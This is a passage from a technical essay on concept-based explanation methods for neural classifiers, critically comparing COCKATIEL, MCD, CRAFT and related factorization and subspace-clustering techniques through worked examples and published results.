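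This mismatch explains most of COCKATIEL's lead at l = 10. Halving the chunk length halves the text that ConRAT can select for an aspect, and a ten-word chunk cannot cover a longer annotated sentence, so its recall drops sharply. Halving the number of concepts places no such limit on COCKATIEL, whose average recall stays the same. The 6-point lead at l = 20 is less distorted, though it still compares COCKATIEL using 20 concepts with ConRAT using 20-word chunks. Antognini and Faltings kept ConRAT's chunks at 20 words and varied the number of concepts, obtaining average F1 scores of 41.4, 44.9 and 32.8 for 5, 10 and 20 concepts. Those averages include a fifth aspect, the overall impression, which Jourdan and colleagues left out, so they don't settle how much of COCKATIEL's lead comes from the mismatch.

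Jourdan and colleagues claim better precision, recall and F1 for COCKATIEL, but ConRAT is more precise at l = 20. COCKATIEL gets its higher F1 by selecting more text. On taste, for example, its recall is 73.3 against ConRAT's 33.9, and its precision is 36.1 against 56.5. It probably also helps that both its excerpts and the annotations in this test are sentences, so one correct choice covers an entire annotated passage.

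How the researchers matched concepts to aspects also favours COCKATIEL. For each aspect, they chose the concept with the highest F1 on the whole annotated set and reported that F1. Using the same data to choose the best of 20 candidates and to score it makes it look somewhat better than it is. Antognini and Faltings also matched concepts to aspects after the fact, by hand, but had only five concepts to choose from. Choosing concepts on half of the reviews and scoring them on the other half would have removed the problem.

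The underlying models also differ. ConRAT uses recurrent networks with fixed word vectors, while RoBERTa was pretrained on a very large body of text. The papers also separate good from bad beers differently, since a rating of 3 counts as positive for ConRAT and negative for COCKATIEL. RoBERTa's higher accuracy, 95.2% against 91.4%, is therefore no evidence about the explanation methods.

A model trained only to predict an overall verdict has a direction in its last hidden layer that identifies sentences about appearance fairly well, with an F1 of 69.4 at l = 20. The best direction for palate reaches only 32.4, about the same as ConRAT's. It is unclear whether fine-tuning created these directions, because RoBERTa may have already separated the topics and the researchers did not run the same test on the model before fine-tuning.

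Jourdan and colleagues point out that the test did not take concept importance into account. A concept could match the aroma sentences perfectly and have no effect on the prediction. They examined faithfulness separately by deleting and inserting concepts on IMDB film reviews.

### RoBERTa and an LSTM on film reviews

The researchers also compared two networks, RoBERTa and an LSTM, on the film reviews. For RoBERTa, three concepts per class accounted for almost all the importance. The researchers named the positive class's concepts "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and "good comedy or family movie", and the negative class's "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring movie". For the LSTM, a single concept dominated each class, mostly positive language for one and negative language for the other.

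Jourdan and colleagues conclude that COCKATIEL confirmed their intuition that RoBERTa represents the task much more richly than the LSTM does. This is plausible, and such a difference can't be seen in accuracy figures. But they factorized RoBERTa's activations into 20 concepts and the LSTM's into 5, so RoBERTa could have more important concepts for that reason alone. The LSTM's input vocabulary also had only about a thousand entries, which left out most of the words that could separate a technically accomplished film from a pleasant family comedy. A fair comparison would use the same number of concepts for both networks and several training runs of each, instead of the paper's one.

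They also argue that a model that predicts badly must have bad concepts. The later *Interpreto* paper, which Jourdan co-wrote, is more cautious. It states that an unreadable concept may come from a bad model, a bad factorization or a bad interpretation, and that nobody has a way to tell which.

### Naming concepts, and later versions of the method

A person has to name each concept, for example "middling movie", after looking at the highlighted words. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that the names depend on who is looking, and suggest topic models, which find common themes in texts, as a more objective aid. They concede that they chose the sizes of the excerpts and masked elements by trial and error, and that other settings may suit other tasks. They did not test simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Poché and colleagues later ran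 such tests in *ConSim*, using language models in place of people.

Language models can now propose the names too, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. In an example from the *Interpreto* paper, the library factorized activations from a small language model reading 100 news items, and GPT-4.1-nano labelled the resulting concepts. The first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". A reader can't tell from these labels whether the factorization split one concept into four or the labelling model missed real differences.

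Interpreto also re-implements COCKATIEL, the method by Jourdan and colleagues, but mainly its first step. This version raises an error on negative activations unless the user turns on clipping. Clipping changes only the copy of the activations used in the factorization, so a deployed classifier's predictions stay the same. The library scores concepts by multiplying each coefficient by a gradient instead of computing Sobol indices. Its developers still list tracing a concept back to the input as future work, so users who want COCKATIEL's word masking have to write it themselves. The developers cite a 2026 case study on NOTAMs, the notices that warn pilots of hazards, as evidence that the library is useful in industry.

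The most direct application of the approach is TaCo, a method that COCKATIEL's first author presents in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (Jourdan, 2024), a doctoral thesis on fairness in language processing. TaCo finds concepts in a transformer's representation of a text, estimates how much each one helps to predict a sensitive attribute, and removes the most predictive ones to make the representation less biased. The *Interpreto* paper lists TaCo under singular value decomposition, which allows negative values. Keeping values non-negative matters less for deleting a concept than for interpreting it.

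## MCD: concepts as subspaces of several dimensions

MCD, unlike CRAFT and COCKATIEL, lets a concept span several dimensions and allows negative numbers. Vielhaben and colleagues wanted to assume as little as possible about the shape of a concept, because a method that imposes a shape may return concepts the classifier doesn't use.

### From single neurons to subspaces

They compare four definitions of a concept, from the most restrictive to the most general:

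1. A single neuron, which in a convolutional network means one channel.
2. A direction that mixes several channels, with every concept at right angles to all the others. PCA finds concepts of this kind.
3. A direction at any angle to the others. TCAV, ACE and the NMF version of ICE use this definition, and so do CRAFT and COCKATIEL, which also rule out negative numbers.
4. A linear subspace with any number of dimensions, at any angle to the others. A line through the origin has one dimension and a plane through the origin has two.

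MCD uses the subspace definition, which includes the other three as special cases.

A classifier is trained to give correct answers, and Vielhaben and colleagues point out that nothing in this training keeps its concepts at right angles to each other. They give the example of animal parts. A dog's head and fur usually appear together and are evidence for the same class, so the network may well represent them with similar activations. A method that requires right angles has to assign whatever the two share to only one of them.

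Nothing in training limits a concept to one direction either. Along a single direction, a concept can vary only in amount, but a car wheel also looks different from the side and from the front. Suppose side views gave activations such as (3, 0, 0) and front views (0, 3, 0). A method limited to single directions would produce two wheel concepts, or one direction between them that fits neither view well, whereas a plane contains both. Vielhaben and colleagues want to avoid splitting one concept into many, since a short list is easier to use.

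This is a good argument against assuming that concepts are single directions or lie at right angles to each other, but it doesn't show that a network's concepts really have several dimensions. A set of single directions can span any subspace, so a long enough list of them can reproduce the same activations. MCD also claims that certain directions belong together, and the reliability of that claim depends on the quality of the clustering.

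MCD still assumes that concepts are linear. Vielhaben and colleagues defend this for the last layer before a linear head by saying that subspaces are the most general structure the head can separate. That claim is too strong, because the activations on either side of the head's flat boundary can form a curved cloud. Two of MCD's three developers later dropped the assumption. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) calls linearity hard to verify and controversial, and defines concepts as manifolds, which may be curved. The paper compares the representations of different vision transformers, so it didn't need concept contributions that add up to a logit.

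### Finding the subspaces

The user first chooses a set of images, from one class or the whole training set. Like ICE, MCD takes the activation vector at every grid position, then draws a random sample of these vectors. It doesn't need to crop and magnify parts of the images.

The next task is to sort these vectors into groups that each lie near one subspace, without knowing the subspaces in advance. Distance is a poor guide. Two vectors in the same plane can be far apart, and vectors from different planes can be close together near the origin. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, solved this problem by asking which vectors can rebuild one another:

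aᵢ = Σ rᵢⱼaⱼ, where j ≠ i

The method writes each vector aᵢ as a weighted sum of other vectors in the sample, with as few non-zero weights rᵢⱼ as possible. A vector in a plane needs only two others from that plane, provided they point in different directions. In a three-dimensional illustration with three subspaces and ten points in each, the method reconstructed a point from two others in its own subspace. Minimizing the number of non-zero weights is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead minimizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, a convex problem that also favours zero weights.

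The weights then give each pair of vectors a similarity, |rᵢⱼ| + |rⱼᵢ|, which links the two even if only one helped to rebuild the other. Spectral clustering treats these similarities as links in a network and looks for groups of vectors with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

For data without noise, Elhamifar and Vidal prove that each vector is represented using only other vectors from its own subspace if the subspaces are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span. If each pair of subspaces shares only the origin, the guarantee also requires large enough angles between them. Real activations are noisy, so MCD probably has the most trouble separating similar concepts, whose subspaces are at small angles, even though it is meant to allow them.

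The original algorithm is too slow for large samples, so Vielhaben and colleagues use a version by You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*. For each activation vector a, it minimizes

λ Σ|rⱼ| + ½(1 − λ) Σrⱼ² + ½γ‖a − Σrⱼaⱼ‖²

The absolute-value term keeps links within one subspace but can leave so few that the subspace splits into separate clusters, and a user would then see two fur concepts where the network has one. The squared term spreads the links over more vectors, which keeps a cluster together but raises the risk of links to the wrong subspace. The parameter λ controls this trade-off, and γ sets the penalty for a poor reconstruction. Vielhaben and colleagues set γ to 10, mainly for speed, and found similar results for values from 5 to 50. Their appendix gives no value for λ.

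They also discard outliers, which are vectors whose weights have an unusually large sum. Their threshold is the 75th percentile, which suggests that they drop a quarter of the sample before the final clustering. This seems inconsistent with their criticism of ACE for discarding segments and clusters by rules of thumb, and with their claim that MCD needs no such processing. Discarding does less harm in MCD than in ACE, because MCD can still break down any vector left out of the clustering, but rare concepts may never get a cluster of their own.

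### How many dimensions does a concept have?

MCD runs PCA on each cluster and keeps the leading components as the concept's basis, the set of perpendicular vectors that span its subspace. Vielhaben and colleagues use the Fukunaga–Olsen rule to decide how many to keep. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much the cluster varies along it, and the rule keeps the components whose eigenvalues are above a fixed fraction of the largest. The default fraction in the software they used is 0.05, according to scikit-dimension's documentation page *skdim.id.lPCA*.

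If a cluster had eigenvalues of 10, 4, 0.8 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.05 times the largest eigenvalue would be 0.5, and the concept would have three dimensions. With a fraction of 0.01 instead, it would have four. Another rule in the same software keeps eigenvalues above the average, about 3.8 here, and would give two dimensions. Bac, Mirkes and colleagues (2021), in *scikit-dimension*, applied 19 estimators to more than 500 datasets and found that the range of estimates differed considerably between methods, especially among those based on PCA.

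In a ResNet-50 trained with an improved procedure, MCD's concepts had 44 dimensions on average. This figure depends on both the network and the rule that sets the concepts' size. A looser threshold would give every concept more dimensions, and concepts with more dimensions cover more of the activation space whether or not they are meaningful.

The MCD paper doesn't mention how it treats the average vector in PCA, which matters to anyone reproducing the method. PCA normally subtracts the average first and describes the variation around it, whereas a subspace has to pass through the origin. For the vectors (5, 1, 0), (5, 2, 0) and (5, 3, 0), ordinary PCA finds a single direction, (0, 1, 0), which can't account for the 5 in the first channel. The smallest subspace that contains all three vectors is a plane. *Beyond Scalars* notes that affine subspaces, which needn't pass through the origin,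 would have been a more general choice.

Together, the concepts usually don't span the whole activation space. MCD collects every direction perpendicular to all of them in one extra component, the orthogonal complement. In a ResNet-50, about five concepts of 44 dimensions each span roughly 220 of the 2,048 dimensions, and the complement spans the rest.

### Splitting an activation vector

Once MCD has the concepts and the complement, it can write any activation vector as a sum of one component from each. In the chain saw example from CRAFT, the blade was the direction (1, 1, 0) and the tree trunk was (0, 1, 1). If the blade is instead the plane containing every mixture of channels 1 and 2, and the trunk is still a line, then only the trunk uses channel 3. That channel therefore determines the trunk's component, and the rest of the vector is the blade's component.

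| Activation vector | Blade component | Trunk component | Blade length | Trunk length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 2) | (3, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 2) | 3.16 | 2.83 |

The vector (2, 3, 1) splits the same way as in CRAFT. CRAFT could only approximate (3, 0, 0), because its blade always used channels 1 and 2 in equal amounts, but the plane contains this vector and so reproduces it exactly. The last row shows a drawback. Although the activations are all positive, the blade component contains a −1, which cancels part of the trunk's contribution to channel 2, and NMF rules out this kind of cancellation.

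The plane and the line together span all three dimensions, so the complement is empty here. If the layer had a fourth channel that neither concept used, that channel would be the complement. In general, the split can be computed by solving one system of linear equations, without optimization.

Projecting the vector onto each concept separately would give the wrong answer because the line isn't perpendicular to the plane. For (2, 3, 1), the projections are (2, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 2), which add up to (2, 5, 2). Standard MCD doesn't assume that its subspaces are perpendicular, although Puścian (2026) says it does and computes components by such projections in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, a set of university slides.

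Vielhaben and colleagues assume instead that any two subspaces meet only at the origin, and report that this held in all their experiments. That condition is too weak to guarantee a unique split. The lines along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) meet only at the origin, but (2, 2, 0) can be written as either 2(1, 1, 0) or 2(1, 0, 0) + 2(0, 1, 0). Uniqueness requires independence in Elhamifar and Vidal's sense. Independence is likely with about 220 concept dimensions out of 2,048, but a layer of 768 channels, the width of the Swin transformer that Vielhaben and colleagues also tested, could hold at most 17 independent concepts of 44 dimensions each.

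Even a unique split can be unstable. Suppose the trunk line were (0, 1, 0.1), which almost lies in the blade's plane. Then (2, 3, 1) would split into a trunk component of (0, 10, 1) and a blade component of (2, −7, 0). Both are much longer than the original vector and mostly cancel each other. They still add up to it exactly, but neither is very informative about the picture.

### Concept activation maps and prototypes

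The length of a concept's component measures how strongly the concept is present at one position. To make a concept activation map, MCD computes this length at every position in the grid, divides it by the length of the image's longest activation vector, and stretches the result over the photograph. If the three vectors in the table came from one image, the longest would have length 3.74, and the trunk's map would have the values 0.38, 0 and 0.76.

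To show what a concept looks like in general, MCD ranks test images by their highest activation for it and presents the top few as prototypes, each with its map. For the class "police van", Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that the concepts could be windows or livery, livery again, blue lights, buildings and tyres, with the complement mostly covering the background. As in CRAFT, people supplied these names, and they fit only loosely, since "livery" is used for two concepts.

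The length of a component does not determine where in the subspace it lies. In the blade's plane, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) have the same activation although they share no active channel. A multi-dimensional concept should allow this variation, but it makes prototypes harder to interpret. The three images with the highest activation may all come from a small part of a 44-dimensional subspace and leave the rest unrepresented. Opposite components also have the same length, so they count as equally strong. CRAFT avoids both problems because each concept has a single direction and non-negative coefficients.

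An activation map also doesn't show whether a concept counts for or against the class. MCD shows this in a separate relevance heatmap, computed by multiplying each component by the class weight vector. The positive parts of the two maps had an average correlation of 0.45 across ten ImageNet classes. Vielhaben and colleagues treat this correlation as a sanity check, but it also means that a strongly activated region often contributes little to the class.

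The MCD paper uses activation maps to compare three classifiers on the class "beach wagon": an older ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with improved training, and a Swin transformer. It names the older ResNet's five concepts car body, windows, roof, wheels and street, and describes them as narrower than the other two networks' concepts. Its summary of the same comparison states the opposite, that the older ResNet and Swin rely on broad concepts and the newer ResNet on narrow ones. The summary may refer to how much of the class weight vector a few concepts cover rather than to how the maps look, but the paper doesn't explain the change. Judging breadth by eye is a weak basis for either statement.

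### The variants and what each one drops

Because clustering and basis construction are separate steps, Vielhaben and colleagues could swap parts of the method and see what changed. They call the standard version MCD-SSC, where SSC stands for sparse subspace clustering.

| Variant | How it finds concepts | Average dimensions | Angles between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD-SSC | Sparse subspace clustering, then PCA | 44.2 | Any |
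| MCD-kmeans | k-means, then PCA | 74.7 | Any |
| MCD-SSC-ortho | MCD-SSC, then rotation | 44.2 | Right angles |
| ICE/MCD-PCA | PCA on all vectors together | 1 | Right angles |

MCD-kmeans groups vectors by distance instead of searching for subspaces. A faint blade at (1, 1, 0) is much closer to a faint trunk at (0, 1, 1) than to a strong blade at (9, 9, 0), so k-means would probably put the two faint vectors together. PCA would then build a basis that covers both objects. Mixed clusters like this may explain why the concepts from MCD-kmeans had so many dimensions and why Vielhaben and colleagues found them very broad and hard to tell apart.

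MCD-SSC-ortho keeps the size of the subspaces but makes them perpendicular to one another. It starts with the concept that covers the largest share of the class weight vector, rotates the remaining ones until they are perpendicular to it, picks the best of those, and repeats. If the blade's plane came first, the trunk line would turn from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1), and (2, 3, 1) would split into a blade component of (2, 3, 0), which contains everything the two concepts had shared, and a trunk component of (0, 0, 1). In the experiments, one concept likewise covered a fairly broad part of the image, while the others showed little activation.

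ICE/MCD-PCA removes the clustering, the extra dimensions and the free angles between concepts all at once. Vielhaben and colleagues say it corresponds to ICE, but it reproduces only ICE's PCA version, not the NMF version that Zhang and colleagues preferred. Its weak results therefore don't apply to methods that use NMF, such as CRAFT.

No variant limits each concept to a single direction while still allowing any angle between concepts. ACE is the only method in the comparison that does this, but it also segments images and ranks concepts differently. The experiments can therefore suggest that requiring right angles between concepts does harm, but they can't isolate the benefit of giving each concept several dimensions. An NMF variant would have come closer to a fair test.

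### Which layers and networks it works for

MCD can find concepts and draw activation maps at any layer, without a classification head. The maps only require that each position in the layer correspond to a place in the image. Convolutional networks have this property by design, and Vielhaben and colleagues cite evidence that vision transformers acquire it during training.

Exact relevances require a layer with only linear operations after it, so that the concepts' contributions add up to the logit apart from the bias (the completeness relation). The last layer of a ResNet, Inception network or Swin transformer qualifies, since only average pooling and a linear head follow it. Some other vision transformers base their prediction on a classification token, which gathers information from the whole image. MCD can still divide such a network's logit among concepts, but it can't trace their contributions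 back to places in the image. For earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the network with a local linear approximation, which would make the relevances approximate, but they didn't test this.

Puścian ran into this limit with SigLIP, a model that matches images with texts and has no class logits to explain. Activation maps could still be computed without logits, but the results were mixed. In one photograph, separate concepts covered a dog, the ground and a ball, while in another no concept was specific to one animal. To get relevances, Puścian had to train a linear classifier on top of the encoder. Those relevances explain the added classifier's decisions, and the slides list the resulting bias as an open problem.

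### Should a method make its concepts easier to understand?

Some other methods penalise similarity between concepts during discovery, and some classifiers are trained to use concepts that people have labelled. Vielhaben and colleagues impose no such constraints when explaining a trained network. They argue that pushing an explanation towards familiar concepts could hide what the network learned and make it seem more understandable than it is. An auditor looking for a hidden bias, or a scientist using a network to find unknown patterns in tissue samples, also needs to see the unfamiliar concepts.

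The MCD paper concedes in its discussion that the results may confuse non-experts, because networks probably don't rely entirely on human-like features. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrugge, 2025) later modified MCD for this reason.

Leaving out penalties that favor readable concepts is reasonable for an audit, but the number of clusters, the outlier threshold and the rule for counting dimensions still shape MCD's concepts. None of these choices comes from the network. When an auditor can't make sense of a concept, the network may be using a pattern that people don't recognize, or the clustering may have mixed two ordinary patterns.

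## Directions or subspaces: the assumptions about concept structure

Every concept discovery method assumes something about the form of a concept before it looks for any, so an auditor who can't interpret a concept has the same reason for doubt with CRAFT, COCKATIEL and MCD. All three assume that concepts are linear, but they differ on most other points.

| Assumption | CRAFT | COCKATIEL | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
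| Sign | Non-negative | Non-negative | Any |
| Dimensions per concept | One | One | One or more |
| Concepts per piece during discovery | Several | Several | One |
| Piece of the input | Pooled crop | Text excerpt | Grid position |
| Scope | One predicted class | One predicted class | Any set of images |
| Linear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Sign

Non-negative parts are the wrong model for a concept that shows up as a drop in activation. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, describe a ResNet-50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, so darkness had become evidence for the class.

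Suppose a network represented darkness only as a lack of brightness, so that a street gave the activations (3, 3) by day and (3, 1) at night. If negative numbers were allowed, darkness would be the direction (0, −1). NMF allows only nonnegative numbers, so it can't use that direction. It could still fit both scenes exactly with "street" as (3, 1) and "brightness" as (0, 2), but darkness would then appear only as a zero coefficient for brightness. CRAFT measures importance by scaling coefficients down, which doesn't change a zero, so if darkness made the network misclassify the night photograph, the importance scores for that photograph would miss the cause. This problem doesn't arise if some channels respond to darkness.

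Allowing both signs also has a drawback. In a network that classifies birds, Leemann and colleagues found a direction with white birds at one end and black birds at the other. NMF would need two concepts to represent both ends. MCD could represent them in one concept, but its activation maps show only length, so a white bird and a black bird could look the same on those maps.

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues measured some of the drawbacks of each constraint. They treat concept extraction as dictionary learning, which means reconstructing data from a set of reusable patterns, here the concept bank. They ran PCA, k-means and NMF on the last layer of three image networks, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. The ResNet-50 results are below, and lower is better in every row except the second.

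| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients equal to zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in concepts between subsets of the images | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between the distributions of real and rebuilt activations | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from rebuilt activations to the nearest real ones | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

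No method can reach a lower error than PCA with the same number of directions, and NMF's sign constraint adds only 0.03 to that error here. NMF's concepts were also much more stable than PCA's. Its rebuilt activations stayed closer to real ones, probably because PCA can produce negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. PCA also finds directions of variation, so it may miss a pattern present in every image of a class, such as a dog's head.

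Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF strikes a balance between PCA and k-means. This is fair, although NMF isn't the outright best on any of the five ResNet-50 measures. Their comparison doesn't include a subspace method, so it gives a reason to prefer NMF to PCA or k-means, but no reason to prefer it to MCD.

### Dimension

A single direction is too restrictive for a concept that varies in kind as well as in amount. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites language-model research that found both one-dimensional and multidimensional concepts. Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week form a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. Moving along one direction can make an activation more or less like Wednesday, but it can't pass through all seven days and return to the start. Other researchers found that a single direction can represent truth. MCD can accommodate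 both cases because it sets the number of dimensions separately for each concept.

Hindupur and colleagues also tested what happens when a method uses the same number of directions for every input. They generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, with between 6 and 126 dimensions per cluster, and trained several sparse autoencoders on them. The TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number k of coefficients active for every input, explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. CRAFT and COCKATIEL don't fix the number of active concepts, so they could use several directions to represent one varied concept. But neither method records which directions belong together, so an analyst would see them as separate concepts.

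MCD's assumption fails in the opposite case, when the directions in a subspace are unrelated. The head is of limited use for checking this. A concept contributes v·aₗ to the class logit, where v is the head's weight vector for the class and aₗ is the concept's component of the activation vector. Only the part of v inside the subspace affects this product. The "police van" logit therefore depends on a 44-dimensional concept through just one direction, and changes to the component at right angles to that direction don't affect the logit.

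The other 43 dimensions may matter to other classes, and they help describe how the concept looks. But once the split is known, they don't help explain a single logit. They are therefore less useful to someone who wants to know why the network chose "police van" than to someone who wants to know what the network represents.

### Overlap and the choice of pieces

CRAFT allows several concepts in one crop. MCD's clustering assigns each grid vector to a single concept or discards it as an outlier, so discovery in MCD resembles k-means with subspaces in place of cluster centres. However, MCD later splits new vectors among all the concepts.

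Sparse subspace clustering works badly if most grid positions contain mixtures of concepts. For example, if pure blade vectors are multiples of (1, 1, 0) and pure trunk vectors are multiples of (0, 1, 1), a position where the saw meets the tree might have the activations (1, 3, 2). The method can rebuild that vector from one blade vector and one trunk vector, which links the two groups. With enough mixed positions, the groups could merge into one two-dimensional concept, "saw in a tree".

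A concept may therefore have several dimensions either because the concept itself varies or because the clustering joined things that occur together. The average of 44 dimensions in MCD's experiments is compatible with both explanations. Each position in a late layer draws on a wide area of the photograph, so mixtures are probably common. However, Vielhaben and colleagues show that MCD can sometimes separate related parts. In one photograph of a golden retriever, it assigned the head and the fur to different concepts, while both variants with perpendicular concepts merged them.

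CRAFT's crops make mixtures even more likely, because pooling averages everything inside a crop. These averages still fit both definitions of a concept, since the average of sums of parts is also a sum of parts, and the average of vectors in a plane lies in that plane. But averaging makes pure examples rarer, and a unique NMF solution depends on them.

Pooling also removes spatial arrangement. If a network recognised cars by windows above wheels, a crop with the same activations rearranged would have the same average. Grid positions preserve the arrangement, but MCD clusters each position separately, so it would find the arrangement only if the encoder had already stored it at individual positions. COCKATIEL has a similar problem when the meaning of a sentence depends on the one before it.

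### Scope

CRAFT and COCKATIEL usually find concepts for one class at a time, which is misleading if the network uses the same concept for many classes. For example, beach wagons and police vans both have wheels. Running CRAFT once on each class would return two wheel directions, but would not show whether the network has one wheel pattern or two.

With 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CRAFT would produce 25,000 directions in a layer of 2,048 dimensions. Fel and colleagues note in *A Holistic Approach* that the combined dictionaries usually have more concepts than the layer has dimensions. They connect this with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The count alone is weak evidence for superposition, because many of the directions could represent concepts already found for other classes.

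MCD can also find one set of concepts for all classes. This avoids repetition, but a concept that matters only to a few classes may contribute too few vectors to form a cluster. Also, at most 46 independent concepts of 44 dimensions each fit into 2,048 dimensions, which is very few for 1,000 classes. The alternative is to find concepts for each class separately and compare them afterwards. Vielhaben and colleagues provide a suitable measure, the Grassmann distance, which combines the angles between two subspaces.

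### When is the answer unique?

If several sets of concepts fit the same activations equally well, the choice between them comes from the algorithm and not from the network. In the earlier chain saw example, NMF could describe crops 3 and 4, (1, 3, 2) and (3, 4, 1), either as blade and trunk or with the crops themselves as concepts. In general, for any matrix T that has an inverse,

UWᵀ = (UT)(T⁻¹Wᵀ)

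so every T that leaves both new matrices without negative entries gives another exact solution.

The choice can change the explanation. Suppose the class weight vector is (2, −1, 1). The blade direction (1, 1, 0) then has a weight of 1 and the trunk direction (0, 1, 1) has a weight of 0, so an analyst would conclude that the trunk is irrelevant. If crops 3 and 4 are the concepts instead, their weights are 1 and 3. Both then raise the logit, and the analyst cannot see that the trunk makes no difference. The logits are 1 for crop 3 and 3 for crop 4 in either case.

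MCD has a different gap, because any two of its subspaces can meet only at the origin without the whole set being linearly independent. An activation vector can then be split among the concepts in more than one way, and the relevances depend on the split. For example, if the concepts are the lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation vector (1, 1) can be split between the first two or assigned entirely to the third. With class weights (1, 1), the relevances are (1, 1, 0) for the first split and (0, 0, 2) for the second.

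There are infinitely many splits in between and beyond, because for any number t,

(1, 1) = (1 − t)(1, 0) + (1 − t)(0, 1) + t(1, 1)

The relevances are then (1 − t, 1 − t, 2t). With t = −1 they are (2, 2, −2), and the third concept appears to count against the class. The total is 2 for every t, so a correct total is no evidence that the split is correct.

If two subspaces overlap, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest removing the shared part from both and treating it as a separate concept. That wouldn't help here because any two of the lines share only the origin.

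The best defence of MCD is that the feature space normally has enough dimensions for a few subspaces of moderate size to be independent. Three lines in a plane are always dependent, but three randomly chosen lines in three-dimensional space almost never are. Likewise, randomly chosen subspaces of the number and size that MCD found in the improved ResNet-50 would be independent with probability one. The three-lines example therefore shows a gap in the stated assumption, but probably not an error in the published ResNet results.

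The defence is weaker for larger sets of concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues also ran MCD with up to 30 concepts per class. At 44 dimensions each, 30 concepts would fit into the feature space of a ResNet-50 but not into that of the Swin transformer.

Concepts from the same class aren't random, so their subspaces could be nearly linearly dependent, which would make the split of a feature vector into concept components unstable. MCD's concepts had an average Grassmann distance of 1.19 radians, or about 68 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for perpendicular subspaces. This suggests the subspaces are well separated, but each distance combines dozens of angles, so it could hide a few very small ones, and it compares only two concepts at a time. A better check would be to put all the basis vectors into one matrix and compute its smallest singular value, which is zero if the split isn't unique and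 close to zero if it is unstable.

### Can a method recover concepts that are already known?

Independence makes the split unique only once the subspaces are fixed, and a different clustering would give different subspaces. Leemann and colleagues studied this earlier step. They call a method identifiable if it provably recovers the components that generated the data, apart from their order and scale. In their setting, each image comes from K known quantities z, such as an object's colour and size, and the encoder mixes them linearly into activations:

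a = Dz

The method must use only the activations a to find a matrix M such that each entry of Ma is a fixed multiple of one entry of z.

PCA recovers the components if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie at right angles in the activation space. Independent component analysis (ICA) doesn't need right angles, but it requires the components to be statistically independent, and at most one of them may have a Gaussian distribution. Darkness and jack-o'-lanterns violate both sets of conditions because they tend to occur together.

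Leemann and colleagues proposed two criteria that allow components to be correlated. Disjoint mechanism analysis assumes that each component affects different pixels. Independent mechanism analysis only requires the components' effects on the pixels to be perpendicular, but it needs a further condition to rule out ambiguous cases. Without it, if two components such as "left sky" and "right sky" always affected the image equally, the method could return "upper sky" and "lower sky" instead.

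They then trained a small classifier on computer-generated pictures of geometric objects, in which they controlled six properties and could correlate two of them. A smaller s means a stronger correlation. A score of 1 would mean that each discovered direction matched exactly one property.

| Method | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.409 |
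| Independent mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.295 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.435 |

ICA was clearly best without correlation, but its score fell by half at s = 0.2. Disjoint mechanism analysis did best in both correlated cases, though 0.435 is still far from full recovery. The setting was also easier than ImageNet, since the classifier had six activations for six properties.

The theorems assume that concepts are single directions of either sign, so they don't directly cover NMF or MCD. But they weaken Vielhaben and colleagues' argument that the most general definition gives the most faithful concepts, because a looser definition rules out fewer wrong answers, and Leemann and colleagues obtained guarantees only by adding assumptions.

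Vielhaben and colleagues could reply that MCD looks for the concepts a model has learned, which needn't match the quantities that generated its data. They say this when they distinguish MCD from classifiers designed around known concepts. But Leemann and colleagues argue that if a method can't recover known components, there is no sign that it will be reliable on unknown ones. This seems a fair test, provided that the encoder contains those components. CRAFT and COCKATIEL would have to pass it too.

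### Sparse autoencoders and curved concepts

Recent research on sparse autoencoders gives further evidence about the stability and shape of concepts. Unlike CRAFT's factorization, sparse autoencoders typically use more directions than the layer has dimensions.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoders four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from different runs as closely as possible and averaged their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.5 for a TopK autoencoder trained on the vision model DINOv2. They suggest the rough interpretation that half the concepts stayed and half were new. But the average would be the same if every direction had turned by 60 degrees, so it doesn't show how many concepts stayed.

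Convex NMF and semi-NMF, two variants of the factorization CRAFT uses, were more stable than the autoencoders but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Ordinary NMF couldn't be used because some activations were negative. To stabilize the autoencoders, the researchers required each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. They report that a slightly relaxed version matched the best reconstruction results and was much more stable.

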